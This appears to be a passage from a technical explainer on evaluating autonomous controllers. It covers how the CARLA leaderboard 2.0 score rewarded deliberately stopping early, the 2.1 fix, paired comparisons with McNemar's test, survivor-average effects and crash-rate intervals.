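Each route runs through a simulated town with other traffic. Route completion is the percentage of the route's distance that the car covers. The infraction penalty is a number that starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation. The main score multiplies the two:

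driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

A car that finishes without an infraction scores 100. The leaderboard calculates the score for each route and then averages over routes.

A collision does not end the episode in this benchmark, so a car can collide more than once per episode. Researchers therefore usually count collisions per kilometre rather than the share of episodes with a crash. The episode does end early if the car strays more than 30 m from the route or does nothing for 180 seconds of simulated time.

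In version 2.0, the penalty was the product of one factor for each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* set the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that hit two vehicles and ran a red light had a penalty of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.252, so it scored about 25 if it finished the route. Version 1.0 also multiplied the factors, and *LangProp* (2024) lists the same five for it.

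But version 2.0 had much longer routes. Its official test routes average 10.3 km, compared with about 1.5 km for Longest6, a set of routes designed for version 1.0. A car that hits one vehicle per kilometre and finishes would score about 46 on a 1.5 km route and 0.5 on a 10.3 km one.

### Why stopping early paid

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when a car should stop. They assume that infractions build up steadily with distance. Let L be the route length in kilometres, x the fraction completed, and I the factor by which the penalty shrinks per kilometre. After Lx kilometres the penalty is I^(Lx), so

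expected score ≈ 100 × x × I^(Lx)

The slope of this curve is 100 × I^(Lx) × (1 + Lx ln I), which is zero at

x = −1 / (L ln I)

Their own system was a version of TransFuser++, a neural network that learns to drive by imitating a rule-based program. From its infractions on the public validation routes, they estimated I = 0.43. With L = 10.295, the best place to stop is 11.5% of the way along the route, or after 1.18 km. The formula gives a score of 4.2 for stopping there and 0.02 for finishing the route.

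The best stopping distance, −1/ln I, depends only on how often the car commits infractions. At I = 0.43, every additional 100 m lowers the penalty factor by about 8%. The same 100 m adds 10% to the car's progress after 1 km but only 2% after 5 km.

Route length matters because the car may reach the end before it reaches the best stopping distance. On a 10.3 km route, stopping early raises the score whenever I is below 0.907. For a car whose only infractions are collisions with other vehicles, that means more than about two collisions per route. On a 1.5 km route the threshold is about 0.51, so a car has to drive much worse before stopping early helps.

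Even PDM-Lite, a very good driver, was close to the threshold. This rule-based program, which TransFuser++ imitated, reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. It covered 92% of the validation routes with an average penalty of 0.44, a loss of roughly 7% per kilometre. The break-even loss is about 8% per kilometre for these routes, which average 12.4 km.

### The same network, driving on and stopping

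Zimmerlin (2024), in *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, describes how the team used this result. The test routes seemed to have fewer hazards than the validation routes, so the team chose to stop the car after 1.5 km instead of 1.18 km. The software measured the distance with the car's speed sensor and then set the target speed to zero. The car stood still until the leaderboard ended the route.

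Zimmerlin and colleagues also tested two networks on the 20 validation routes, one trained on data from every town and one trained without data from the test town. They ran each network with and without a stop after 1 km. The last column shows their proposed replacement score, explained later in this section.

| Training data | After 1 km | Route completion | Infraction penalty | Driving score | Normalised score |
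|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 4.94 |
| All towns | stops | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 | 2.27 |
| Test town withheld | drives on | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| Test town withheld | stops | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 | 1.30 |

Stopping multiplied the driving score by about five for one network and three and a half for the other, although neither had learned to drive any better. The gain is smaller than the formula suggests. For a car that covers 68.5% of a 12.4 km route at I = 0.43, the formula predicts a score of about 0.05, but the actual score was 0.96. Real infractions are unevenly spread, and a few routes with hardly any infractions probably raised the average.

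The team chose the stopping distance in advance to raise the score, so the car stopped whether or not there was danger ahead. One could still argue that a car that crashes this often ought to stop.

Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CarLLaVA*, openly used the same strategy with a network that drives from camera images alone. Their car stopped only when it was steering nearly straight, to avoid being hit while stopped in the middle of a junction. They won the 2024 challenge for cars without a detailed map, scoring 6.87 against 5.18 for the runner-up, TransFuser++.

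The stopping distance mattered at least as much as that lead. The official score was 3.93 with a stop after 1,300 m, 4.49 after 1,800 m, 6.87 after 2,100 m and 6.35 after 2,400 m. Some of this variation is noise, since three later submissions with the 2,100 m stop scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3. Even the lowest of these is higher than the scores for the two shorter distances, but the difference between 2,100 m and 2,400 m is within the noise.

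None of the good entries completed more than 18.1% of its routes, so Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that they all stopped early, deliberately or not. Low completion is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy, though, because a car can also get stuck. On the validation routes, another network, UniAD, covered only 1.4% of the distance even though it had no rule that made it stop.

### A penalty that flattens

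The CARLA leaderboard's organisers changed the formula in March 2025. When they announced version 2.1, they explained that participants had learned to end a route early because driving on risked higher penalties than standing still. They wrote that such strategies "go against the spirit of the leaderboard", since the aim becomes finding the best moment to stop. They kept the routes and traffic scenarios, but advised against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1.

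CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the new penalty as

infraction penalty = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ × nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their coefficient. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. A single infraction costs about as much as before. One vehicle collision gives a penalty of 1/1.7 = 0.59 instead of 0.60. Repeated infractions cost much less, and ten vehicle collisions now leave a penalty of 0.125 instead of 0.006.

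If r is the number of infractions per kilometre, each weighted by its coefficient, then at a steady rate

expected score ≈ 100x / (1 + rLx)

The slope is 100 / (1 + rLx)², which is always positive, so the score keeps rising as the car drives further. But the slope shrinks with distance, and the score cannot exceed 100/(rL).

The table compares the formulas for a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route.

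| Distance driven | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 | 12 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 | 30 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 | 60 |

Under version 2.0, the car scores highest by stopping after about 2 km. Under version 2.1, it scores highest by finishing the route, although the second half adds only 1.4 points. Both versions multiply route completion by a penalty, so the problem came from the shape of the old penalty rather than from combining progress and infractions. Any combined score can reward ending a run early if continuing loses more points than it gains, as happened with drone D when each further second of flight lowered its total.

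Version 2.1 can still reward stopping when the danger is concentrated in one part of a route. Suppose a car drives the first 8 km of a 10 km route cleanly and is certain to hit one vehicle in the last 2 km. It scores 80 if it stops at 8 km and 100/1.7 = 59 if it finishes. A team would have to know where the danger lay to exploit this, which is harder than choosing one stopping distance for every route.

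### Dividing infractions by distance

Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different repair, the normalised driving score. It multiplies route completion by I, the penalty factor per kilometre, instead of by the penalty for the whole distance:

normalised driving score = route completion × I

At a steady infraction rate, this score is 100xI, which increases linearly until the end of the route. In the example with the dangerous last 2 km, the collision is spread over 10 km, so finishing scores 100 × 0.6^(1/10) = 95, more than stopping scores.

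The normalised score can be high even for a car that crashes steadily. In the table above, the car finishes with 60 points after ten collisions. Zimmerlin and colleagues suggest lowering the factors if the scores come out too high, and in their test they multiplied each factor by 0.2. This lowers the factor for a vehicle collision from 0.60 to 0.12, and the same car would finish with 12 points.

In that test, both networks had higher normalised scores when they drove on, 4.94 against 2.27 for the first and 2.12 against 1.30 for the second. The first network covered six times as much of the route when it drove on, so the formula for a steady rate implies a larger margin. That formula leaves out an advantage of short runs. If collisions come at random, averaging one per kilometre, about a third of 1 km runs have none and so get the full factor of 1. With a factor of 0.12 per collision, the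 average I is then about 0.41 over 1 km but 0.15 over 10 km.

Later work has used the normalised score mainly on long routes. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports it for the validation routes and keeps the official score for shorter ones. Its network, which reads the positions of surrounding objects from the simulator, has a normalised score of 28.6, compared with 61.55 for PDM-Lite. The network completes 90.6% of the routes and PDM-Lite 92.35%, so nearly all of the gap in score comes from infractions. Without training data from the test town, the network's normalised score falls to 13.4.

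The choice of score also affects how large an improvement looks. *LEAD* (2025) introduces a successor to TransFuser++ that covers less of the validation routes (39.7% against 50.2%) but commits fewer infractions per kilometre. With the test town withheld from training, the old driving score more than triples, from 1.08 to 3.52, while the normalised score nearly doubles, from 2.12 to 4.04. Part of the larger gain in the old score may come from driving a shorter distance.

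### Collisions beside the score

Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, use the version 2.1 formula and report collisions per kilometre beside it. They gave TransFuser++ an extra input that estimates the risk of a collision, and ran each version three times on the validation routes without early stopping. (They used these routes because the official test server was inactive.)

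| Version of TransFuser++ | Collisions per km | Route completion | Driving score (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.647 | 39.3% | 4.442 |
| With a noisy risk estimate | 1.871 | 36.2% | 4.440 |
| With a sharper risk estimate | 1.609 | 41.9% | 5.069 |
| With the sharper estimate, trained from scratch | 1.583 | 46.4% | 4.881 |

The version with the noisy estimate has practically the same score as the original, although it has 14% more collisions per kilometre. Its average infraction penalty is slightly better, at 0.187 against 0.182. It may have committed fewer infractions of other kinds, or its collisions may have been concentrated on fewer routes.

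The network trained from scratch drives furthest and has the fewest collisions per kilometre, but it scores lower than the version that started from the original network and used the sharper estimate. Koran and colleagues attribute the lower score to infractions other than collisions. The collision rates differ by less than 2%, which is too small to say which network is safer, but the ranking depends on how heavily running a red light is penalized relative to a collision.

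The new score also flattens out for a car that crashes often. If we count all of the original network's collisions as vehicle collisions and ignore its other infractions, the formula gives 5.9 points at 39% of the route and 6.5 at the end. The car no longer gains by stopping early, but driving the remaining 61% would add only 0.6 points.

Much recent work still multiplies the penalties, so the "driving scores" in two papers may be calculated differently. *Safety2Drive* (2025) adopts the version 2.1 formula. *BLUE* (2026) uses the older formula on an updated set of Longest6 routes, notes that longer routes make the score more sensitive to infractions, and reports route completion and the average penalty separately. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) also multiplies the penalties, but tracks collisions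 separately as the "most important safety failures".

Even the older formula has variants. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes two ways of scoring Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 routes of about 150 m each. The first multiplies the score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction, while the second reports speed separately and allows more time. Hydra-NeXt, a driving network, scores 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second.

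On routes this short, stopping early hardly ever improves the combined score, but the score can still hide failures. The best network in *LEAD* has a driving score of 95.2 on Bench2Drive, close to the 96.8 of the rule-based program it learned from. But it completes only 86.8% of routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the program. *LEAD* explains the gap by saying that an infraction near the end of a short route lowers the score only slightly. That explanation does not fit the formula, which multiplies the score for the whole route by the same factor wherever a collision happens.

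Partial credit better explains why the two driving scores differ by less than two points, although the network fails on about four times as many routes. Routes without an infraction score 100, so the network's other 13.2% of routes must average about 64 points for its driving score to be 95.2. That is roughly the score for finishing after one vehicle collision. The program fails on only 3.4% of routes, but those average about 6 points, so most of its failures must be severe.

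Reporting crashes separately requires no further tests, because CARLA's software already lists every infraction on each route and gives the number of each type per kilometre beside the overall scores.

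## How can two controllers be compared when they crash on different episodes?

Reporting crashes separately shows how often each controller fails, but it doesn't make the performance averages comparable. In the invented example of controllers A and B, B crashed on 36 of the 40 gusty starts, so its average error of 0.134 m came almost entirely from calm flights. A's average of 0.18 m covered the full mix of calm and gusty flights. A fairer comparison gives both controllers the same starts and averages their errors only over those where neither crashed.

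In a paired test, each controller runs once from every start, with the same surroundings and the same disturbances, such as gusts. Each start then falls into one of four groups: both controllers survive, only the first survives, only the second survives, or neither does. For A and B the groups are:

| | B survives | B crashes |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 64 starts | 36 starts |
| A crashes | 0 starts | 0 starts |

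Crash rates alone don't usually show whether two controllers crash on the same starts. If each crashes on 10% of starts, those could be the same starts or entirely different ones. If they're different, each controller can handle starts that the other can't, which an engineer trying to improve either would want to know.

### Rescued, kept, harmed and still failed

In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the four groups to judge an add-on for a robot-arm controller. The add-on, called the editor, is a second network that corrects the commands of the original controller, called the base, which stays fixed. They tested three editors on 18 simulated tasks that the editors had not trained on, such as putting a mug on a plate. They used each task's 50 start states twice, which gave 1,800 pairs of episodes per editor. A failure here is an unfinished task rather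 than a crash, but the pairs are sorted the same way.

A pair counts as rescued if only the edited controller succeeds, kept if both succeed, harmed if only the base controller succeeds, and still failed if neither does. The base controller succeeded in 23.3% of episodes.

| Editor | Rescued | Kept | Harmed | Still failed | Success with editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 40.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 36.2% | 57.6% |
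| L2 | 35.2% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 41.4% | 53.7% |
| L3 | 36.8% | 13.2% | 10.2% | 39.8% | 50.0% |

The success rate is the rescued share plus the kept share, and the gain over the base is the rescued share minus the harmed share. L3 rescues slightly more episodes than L2, but its success rate is lower because it harms twice as many episodes that the base would have completed.

That suggests a different fix from the one an engineer might try after seeing only the success rates. L1 and L2 were trained with a penalty for departing from the base's commands, while L3 had only a limit on the size of its corrections. When Huang and colleagues halved L3's corrections in separate runs, the harmed share fell from 11.5% to 5.6% and success rose from 49.3% to 58.3%.

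The groups can also show changes that leave the success rate unchanged. When the task was to put a wine bottle on a cabinet, the base and L2 each succeeded in 55 of 100 episodes. But L2 harmed 18 pairs, so it must also have rescued 18. Some of these changes may come from the simulator, which does not repeat exactly.

Huang and colleagues also counted the actions in each successful episode. They left the count undefined for tasks with no successes, which were two of the 18 tasks for the base and one for L3. An average over the remaining tasks would cover 16 for the base and 17 for L3, so they do not interpret the difference between such averages as a speed-up.

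### Testing the difference in crash rate

One controller may crash less often than another by luck. McNemar's test checks for this using only the starts where the outcomes differ, since a start that both controllers survive, or that both crash on, doesn't favour either. If the two are equally prone to crash, each remaining start is like a coin toss. Let b be the number of starts that only the first controller survives and c the number that only the second survives. Then

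z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z value beyond about 2 in either direction would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For A and B, z is 36/√36 = 6. The chance of 36 coin tosses all landing the same way is about 3 in 100 billion.

The same two crash rates can be strong or weak evidence of a difference between controllers, depending on how the crashes overlap. Suppose the first controller crashes on 10 of 100 starts and the second on 20 of the same 100. If the second crashes on every start where the first does, there are ten starts where only the second crashes and none where only the first does. An exact binomial test gives a p-value (the chance of a split at least this uneven if the controllers are equally crash-prone) of 0.002. If both crash on only two of the same starts, the second alone crashes on 18 and the first alone on 8, and the p-value is 0.08.

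When the two controllers' outcomes differ on only a few starts, the version of McNemar's test matters too. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) give the example of 21 children whose airways doctors tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed over-reactive airways and one recovered from them. The formula for z gives a p-value of 0.034, while the exact calculation gives 0.070. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, giving 0.039 in this example.

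Fagerland and colleagues consider the exact test too cautious. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of cases where there is no difference. The exact test's false alarm rate was below 3% in 88% of the 9,595 scenarios they examined, and this caution makes it miss more real differences. The mid-p test's rate stayed within 5% in every scenario. To detect a difference of 25 percentage points 80% of the time, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test needed 43.

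Recent robotics papers often use the exact version anyway. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) applies it to 100 matched episodes, five on each of 20 tasks, in which the full system succeeded 28 more times than the baseline. *LIBERO-MAX* also uses it, with a Holm correction when comparing its fourteen controllers, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Fourteen controllers make 91 pairs, so without the correction a 5% test could produce four or five false alarms even if all the controllers were equally good.

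McNemar's test also assumes the pairs are independent, so running every start state twice doesn't double the evidence. When Huang and colleagues resample their start states to estimate uncertainty, they keep both runs from the same state together.

### Comparing errors on the starts both survive

A common-survivor comparison restricts the performance averages to the starts that every compared controller survives. A and B share 64 such starts, 60 calm and 4 gusty:

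A: (60 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.30) / 64 = 0.1125 m

B: (60 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.35) / 64 = 0.134 m

B's average is unchanged, but A's has fallen from 0.18 m because it no longer includes the 36 gusty flights that B failed to finish. A now correctly ranks ahead of B.

In a real paired test, the tester would read A's error on those 64 starts from the log. The invented example gives only A's average in gusts, so the calculation assumes that A's error on a gusty start doesn't depend on whether B survives it. This may be slightly wrong. If B survived only the mildest gusts, A probably flew those starts more accurately too, and its average over the 64 starts would be below 0.1125 m. A would fall behind B only if its error on the four gusty starts averaged more than 0.65 m.

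Unlike sorting starts by difficulty, the comparison also removes the penalty for recovering from a gust that crashes the other drone. It does this by excluding that start for both controllers, so the one that recovers gets no credit for it either.

Huang and colleagues made this comparison for the base and L3, which both succeeded in 237 pairs across 13 tasks. With each task weighted equally, the base averaged 184 actions and L3 averaged 139, so L3 was faster overall on these pairs.

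On one task, though, where the robot has to put a pudding to the left of a plate, restricting the comparison to pairs where both controllers succeed reverses the result. Over each controller's own successes, L3 averages 143.5 actions and the base averages 177.9, so L3 looks about a fifth faster. On the 40 pairs where both succeed, L3 averages 175.7 actions and the base averages 145.0, so L3 is about a fifth slower.

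The successes that the two controllers did not share explain the difference. The base succeeded 56 times and L3 72 times. The published averages imply that the 16 successes only the base achieved took about 260 actions on average, and the 32 only L3 achieved took about 103. L3 gained quick successes and lost slow ones, which lowered its average without making it faster on the starts where both succeeded.

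### Patients who can receive only one treatment

Clinical trials have the same problem when patients die before their outcomes are measured, as in Lachin's heart-failure example. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes are Truncated*, call such outcomes "truncated by death". They distinguish them from missing data because the unmeasured value does not exist. The same is true of the outcome for a crashed drone.

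*Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) describes an invented drug trial in which comparing the survivors' quality-of-life scores leads to the wrong conclusion.

| Patients who would | Share | Score with drug | Score without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| survive only with the drug | 40% | 600 | none |
| survive only without the drug | 20% | none | 800 |
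| die either way | 20% | none | none |

The drug adds 200 points for the patients who would survive either way, the only ones with a score in both columns. But treated survivors average (20 × 900 + 40 × 600) / 60 = 700, and untreated survivors average (20 × 700 + 20 × 800) / 40 = 750. The drug seems to lower quality of life by 50 points, partly because it keeps frail patients alive and their low scores reduce the treated average. Rubin calls dropping the dead and comparing the rest "simply wrong in general".

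The table sorts patients by what would happen to them under both treatments, an approach that Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, named principal stratification. A treatment can change who survives, but it can't change which row of the table a patient belongs to. Comparing treatments within a row therefore compares like with like. The average difference for patients who would survive either way is the survivor average causal effect:

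survivor average causal effect = average of (outcome with treatment − outcome without), over patients who would survive both

The idea of restricting the comparison to these patients predates its name. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) traces it to 1986 work by Robins. The common-survivor comparison applies the same idea to controllers. For A and B, the difference is 0.1125 − 0.134, or about −0.022 m.

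Doctors can't calculate the effect so directly, because each patient receives only one treatment. In Rubin's example, a large trial would show that 60% of patients survive with the drug and 40% without it, but the share who would survive either way could be anything from 0% to 40%. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that assigning treatments at random doesn't help, because it reveals the two survival rates but not how they overlap. With a repeatable simulator, the tester can run one controller, reset the world and send the other through the same gust. The log then shows which episodes both controllers survive, which only one survives and which neither survives.

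### What is lost without pairing

Suppose a tester flies A from 100 starts and B from a different 100 with the same mix of weather, but doesn't record the wind. The results are otherwise as before. B survives 64% of its own starts, so it would presumably survive about 64 of A's starts, but the tester doesn't know which ones.

The tester can still calculate a range for A's average error on the shared starts by assuming that A survives wherever B does, which is plausible because A never crashed. The average is 0.1125 m if the shared starts are the 64 on which A had its lowest errors, and (40 × 0.30 + 24 × 0.10) / 64 = 0.225 m if they are the 64 on which it had its highest. B's average of 0.134 m lies between these limits, so the test doesn't show which controller is more accurate, although both flew exactly as well as in the paired test.

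Zhang and Rubin derived limits of this kind, and Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, turned the calculation into a general trimming procedure. If a fraction s₁ of episodes survives under the safer controller and s₂ under the other, the tester removes a share

(s₁ − s₂) / s₁

of the safer controller's surviving episodes, first from the top of its range of errors and then from the bottom. For A and B this share is 36%.

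Lee used the method to study whether Job Corps, a training programme for disadvantaged young people in the United States, raised hourly wages, which exist only for people with a job. Ninety weeks after evaluators randomly assigned the applicants, the estimated effect lay between 4.2% and 4.3%, even though about 54% of people had no wage. The range was narrow because trimming removes only the difference between the two groups' employment rates, which must have been small that week. Similarly, two controllers that crash on 30% and 31% of their starts would give much tighter limits than A and B, even though both crash often.

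Recording the conditions also helps, because the tester can then trim the flights in each kind of weather separately. B survives every calm start, so A's calm flights need no trimming. In gusts, the tester keeps only the four best or four worst of A's 40 flights. If the four worst average 0.65 m or less, A is ahead, and the tester has ranked the two controllers without pairing.

All these limits depend on the assumption that one controller survives every episode that the other survives. In Rubin's drug trial, assuming that nobody survives only without the drug puts the drug's effect between −150 and 0 points, but the true effect is +200. Semenova (2020), in *Better Lee Bounds*, found that the corresponding assumption for Job Corps, that the programme pushes everyone's employment in the same direction, also fails.

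A controller with a higher overall success rate doesn't necessarily succeed everywhere the weaker one does. L3 more than doubled the base's success rate, yet it failed in 183 (44%) of the 420 pairs in which the base had succeeded. Someone who tested the two on separate starts could have missed this and wrongly assumed that L3 could do everything the base could.

### When the shared starts are few or easy

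The 64 shared starts are easier than the full test because they leave out nine-tenths of the gusty flights. A's error of 0.1125 m on those starts is useful for comparing A with B, but A's average error over the full test is 0.18 m. A buyer who expects wind should also see A's error of 0.30 m on the 36 starts where B crashed, even though B has no comparable figure for them.

The comparison also doesn't penalise crashing. If B had crashed on the last four gusty starts too, the shared averages would be 0.10 m for A and 0.12 m for B. The gap would shrink from 0.022 m to 0.020 m, so B would look slightly closer to A even though it crashed more often.

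Adding a controller can change how the others rank, as it can with a common horizon. Suppose controller F never crashes and has an error of 0.09 m in calm air and 0.40 m in gusts. Over all 100 starts, F averages 0.214 m and A averages 0.18 m. If B joins the comparison, only the 64 starts that B completes remain, and F averages 0.109 m against A's 0.1125 m. F now ranks ahead of A because B's crashes removed most of the gusty starts, where F has its largest errors.

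The shared set also shrinks quickly as controllers are added. If fourteen controllers each crash independently on a random 10% of starts, all fourteen survive only about 23% of the starts. Comparing controllers two at a time keeps more starts, but each pair then has its own set, and the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating F and F beating A.

A longer horizon has a similar effect, since more drones crash in a minute than in ten seconds. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) describes this problem in medical studies, where the group of patients who would survive under either treatment can change during follow-up. If a controller's lead grows between the ten-second and one-minute results, the cause may be the extra time or the loss of some starts. The tester can separate the two by recalculating the ten-second result using only the starts that both controllers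 survive for the full minute.

*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* questions how useful such a comparison is for medical decisions when the group is small or empty. A simulator can show which starts are in the group but can't make it larger. L3 and the base both succeed in 237 of their pairs (13%), and five of the 18 tasks have no such pairs. L3's speed advantage on those pairs is therefore weak evidence about the other 87%.

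### When runs do not repeat

Pairing works only if both controllers face the same disturbances as well as the same start. Suppose half of all gusts are mild and half are strong. A has an error of 0.20 m in mild gusts and 0.40 m in strong ones, while B has an error of 0.25 m in mild gusts and crashes in strong ones. If both controllers face the same gust on each start, both complete only the starts with mild gusts, where A's error is 0.20 m and B's is 0.25 m. If each run has its own gust, both complete only the starts where B happened to get a mild one. A's gusts on those starts are still half mild and half strong, so its error averages 0.30 m and it appears worse than B.

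Two simulated runs that start from the same random seed may still have different gusts. This can happen when the simulator draws gusts and sensor noise from a single stream of random numbers, because controllers that behave differently can use up the numbers at different rates. Generating the gusts before the test avoids the problem. Differences in conditions are harder to avoid in a driving test, where other cars react to what the controller does.

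Some simulators give different results on identical runs. When Huang and colleagues ran the base controller twice, about 2% of pairs went from success to failure, so if only a small share of episodes are harmed, the editor may not be the cause.

Results on real robots are less repeatable. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots that learn on real hardware, cites a controller that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and then in 0 of 8 from identical starts, after an unrelated change to the lab. If a second controller had been tested between those two sessions, the comparison would have depended mainly on which session was used. *Mulligan* therefore alternates the compared controllers within one session, using matched starts and blinded evaluation.

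## How should performance and crash rate be reported together?

Either of the two invented drone controllers, A or B, can appear more accurate depending on which average from the earlier sections is used, and none of those averages shows that B crashed on 36 of its 100 flights. The remedy is to report several figures side by side, as in the table below. A crash here means the drone touches the ground or an obstacle before the planned end of its flight, and V is the tracking error the tester assigns to a crashed flight.

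| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Flights started | 100 | 100 |
| Flights removed because of rig faults | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes in calm air | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Crashes in gusts | 0 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Crash rate, with 95% interval | 0% (0% to 4%) | 36% (27% to 46%) |
| Share still flying at each moment | 100% throughout | [blank: crash times not recorded] |
| Average error on own surviving flights | 0.18 m (100 flights) | 0.134 m (64 flights) |
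| Average error on starts both survive | 0.1125 m (64 flights) | 0.134 m (64 flights) |
| All-episode error | 0.18 m | 0.086 m + 0.36 × V |
| Ranks first on all-episode error if V is | above 0.26 m | below 0.26 m |

Someone who read only the row for surviving flights would choose B, the worse controller. Choosing by crash rate alone would give the right answer in this case, A, but a drone that never left the ground would also have a crash rate of 0%. The overall crash rate might also deter a buyer who only flies indoors from choosing B, which has yet to crash there.

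On the shared starts, A leads by about 2 cm, which may look too small to matter. The all-episode error can be just as misleading. If V is 0.35 m, B's error is 0.212 m, which looks like slightly loose tracking even though a third of the drones hit something.

The last row is useful because the threshold is low. B's surviving flights in gusts already have an error of 0.35 m, so anyone who thinks a crash is at least as bad as a poor flight will rank A first, whatever exact penalty they choose. If the threshold had been 5 m, the ranking would have depended on the tester's choice of penalty, and readers would need to know that.

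### What to settle before the first flight

Before the test, the tester should write down the crash definition, the starts, the horizon, the performance measure and the rule for rig faults, because each of them can change the result. A tester who has already seen the results can easily find a reason not to count an inconvenient crash.

Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, define survival precisely enough for others to use the same test. They push a simulated four-legged robot and watch it for 5.5 seconds. The robot survives if its body never makes contact with a force above 1 newton, rolls no more than 0.8 radians (46°) and pitches no more than 1 radian (57°). They add that this does not measure whether the robot resumes the motion it was told to make.

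The crash rate should be calculated over every episode started, except any removed under the rule for rig faults. *RoboAware* does this in its main tests of robot arms, where runs that abort because of a crash or a timeout still count. A side experiment compares a robot-arm system with and without a memory of earlier tasks. Lost connections to an outside service ended about half of the 240 episodes planned for each version. The paper leaves those episodes out, so the row for removed episodes is important there.

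Among the episodes that finished, the version with memory succeeded in 64 of 113 (57%) and the version without it in 20 of 118 (17%). If every interrupted episode had failed, the rates would be 27% and 8%. If every one had succeeded, they would be 80% and 59%. These ranges overlap, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that the interrupted episodes were much like the others. *RoboAware* reports how many episodes finished and limits its claim to those that both versions completed.

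A test report should also count the episodes that failed without a crash. In *TRACE*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to follow a person described in words, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. They tested the network on the same 1,380 episodes before and after the reinforcement learning.

| How the episode ended | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 785 | 784 |
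| Robot lost the person | 446 | 396 |
| Collision | 149 | 200 |

Collisions rose by a third, but a reader who saw only the normal endings would think nothing had changed. The robot lost the person less often, and Lyu and colleagues attribute the extra collisions to its persistence. However, the new collisions did not only replace episodes in which the robot had lost the person. Of the episodes that newly ended in a collision, 69 had previously ended normally and 30 had ended with the person lost.

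### How far to trust a crash rate

Five crashes in 50 flights give a crash rate of 10%, but another 50 flights might easily produce two crashes or nine. An interval shows how much the count could owe to luck. The Wilson interval is a good choice for crash rates because it still works when crashes are rare. If p is the observed rate in n episodes, it contains every true rate π for which

|p − π| ≤ z × √(π(1 − π) / n)

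where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. These are the true rates that would make the observed rate unsurprising. Solving for π gives the two ends:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 5 crashes in 50, the interval runs from about 4% to 21%. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails for a controller like A, which had no crashes in 100 flights. It gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that A can never crash.

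When there are no crashes, the upper limit on the crash rate is easy to work out by hand. If the true crash rate is π, the chance of n flights without a crash is (1 − π)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when π is about 3/n (the rule of three), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper limit is therefore about 6% after 50 flights without a crash, and about 3% after A's 100. The Wilson limits are a little higher (7% and 4%) because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

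Both calculations assume that the episodes are independent and that the starts are a random sample of the conditions of interest. The tester of A and B chose 60 calm starts and 40 gusty ones, so a separate interval for each condition is more informative. The interval for B's crash rate is 0% to 6% in calm air and 77% to 96% in gusts. A buyer can weight these figures by the weather they expect, which they can't do with the overall crash rate of 36%.

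### How many episodes are enough

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a crash rate is below 1% takes about 300 flights without a crash, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one flight crashes, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 475 flights in total.

Comparing two controllers can take even more. If their true crash rates are p₁ and p₂ and each flies its own set of starts, the number of flights per controller needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level is roughly

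n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 20% crash rate from a 10% one takes about 200 flights per controller, and distinguishing 10% from 5% takes about 430. Flying both controllers from the same starting conditions reduces these numbers if they tend to crash from the same ones. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Success* that tests of robot arms often have only 10 to 60 trials. That is enough trials to detect a controller that crashes half the time, but too few to detect a rise in crash rate from 5% to 10%.

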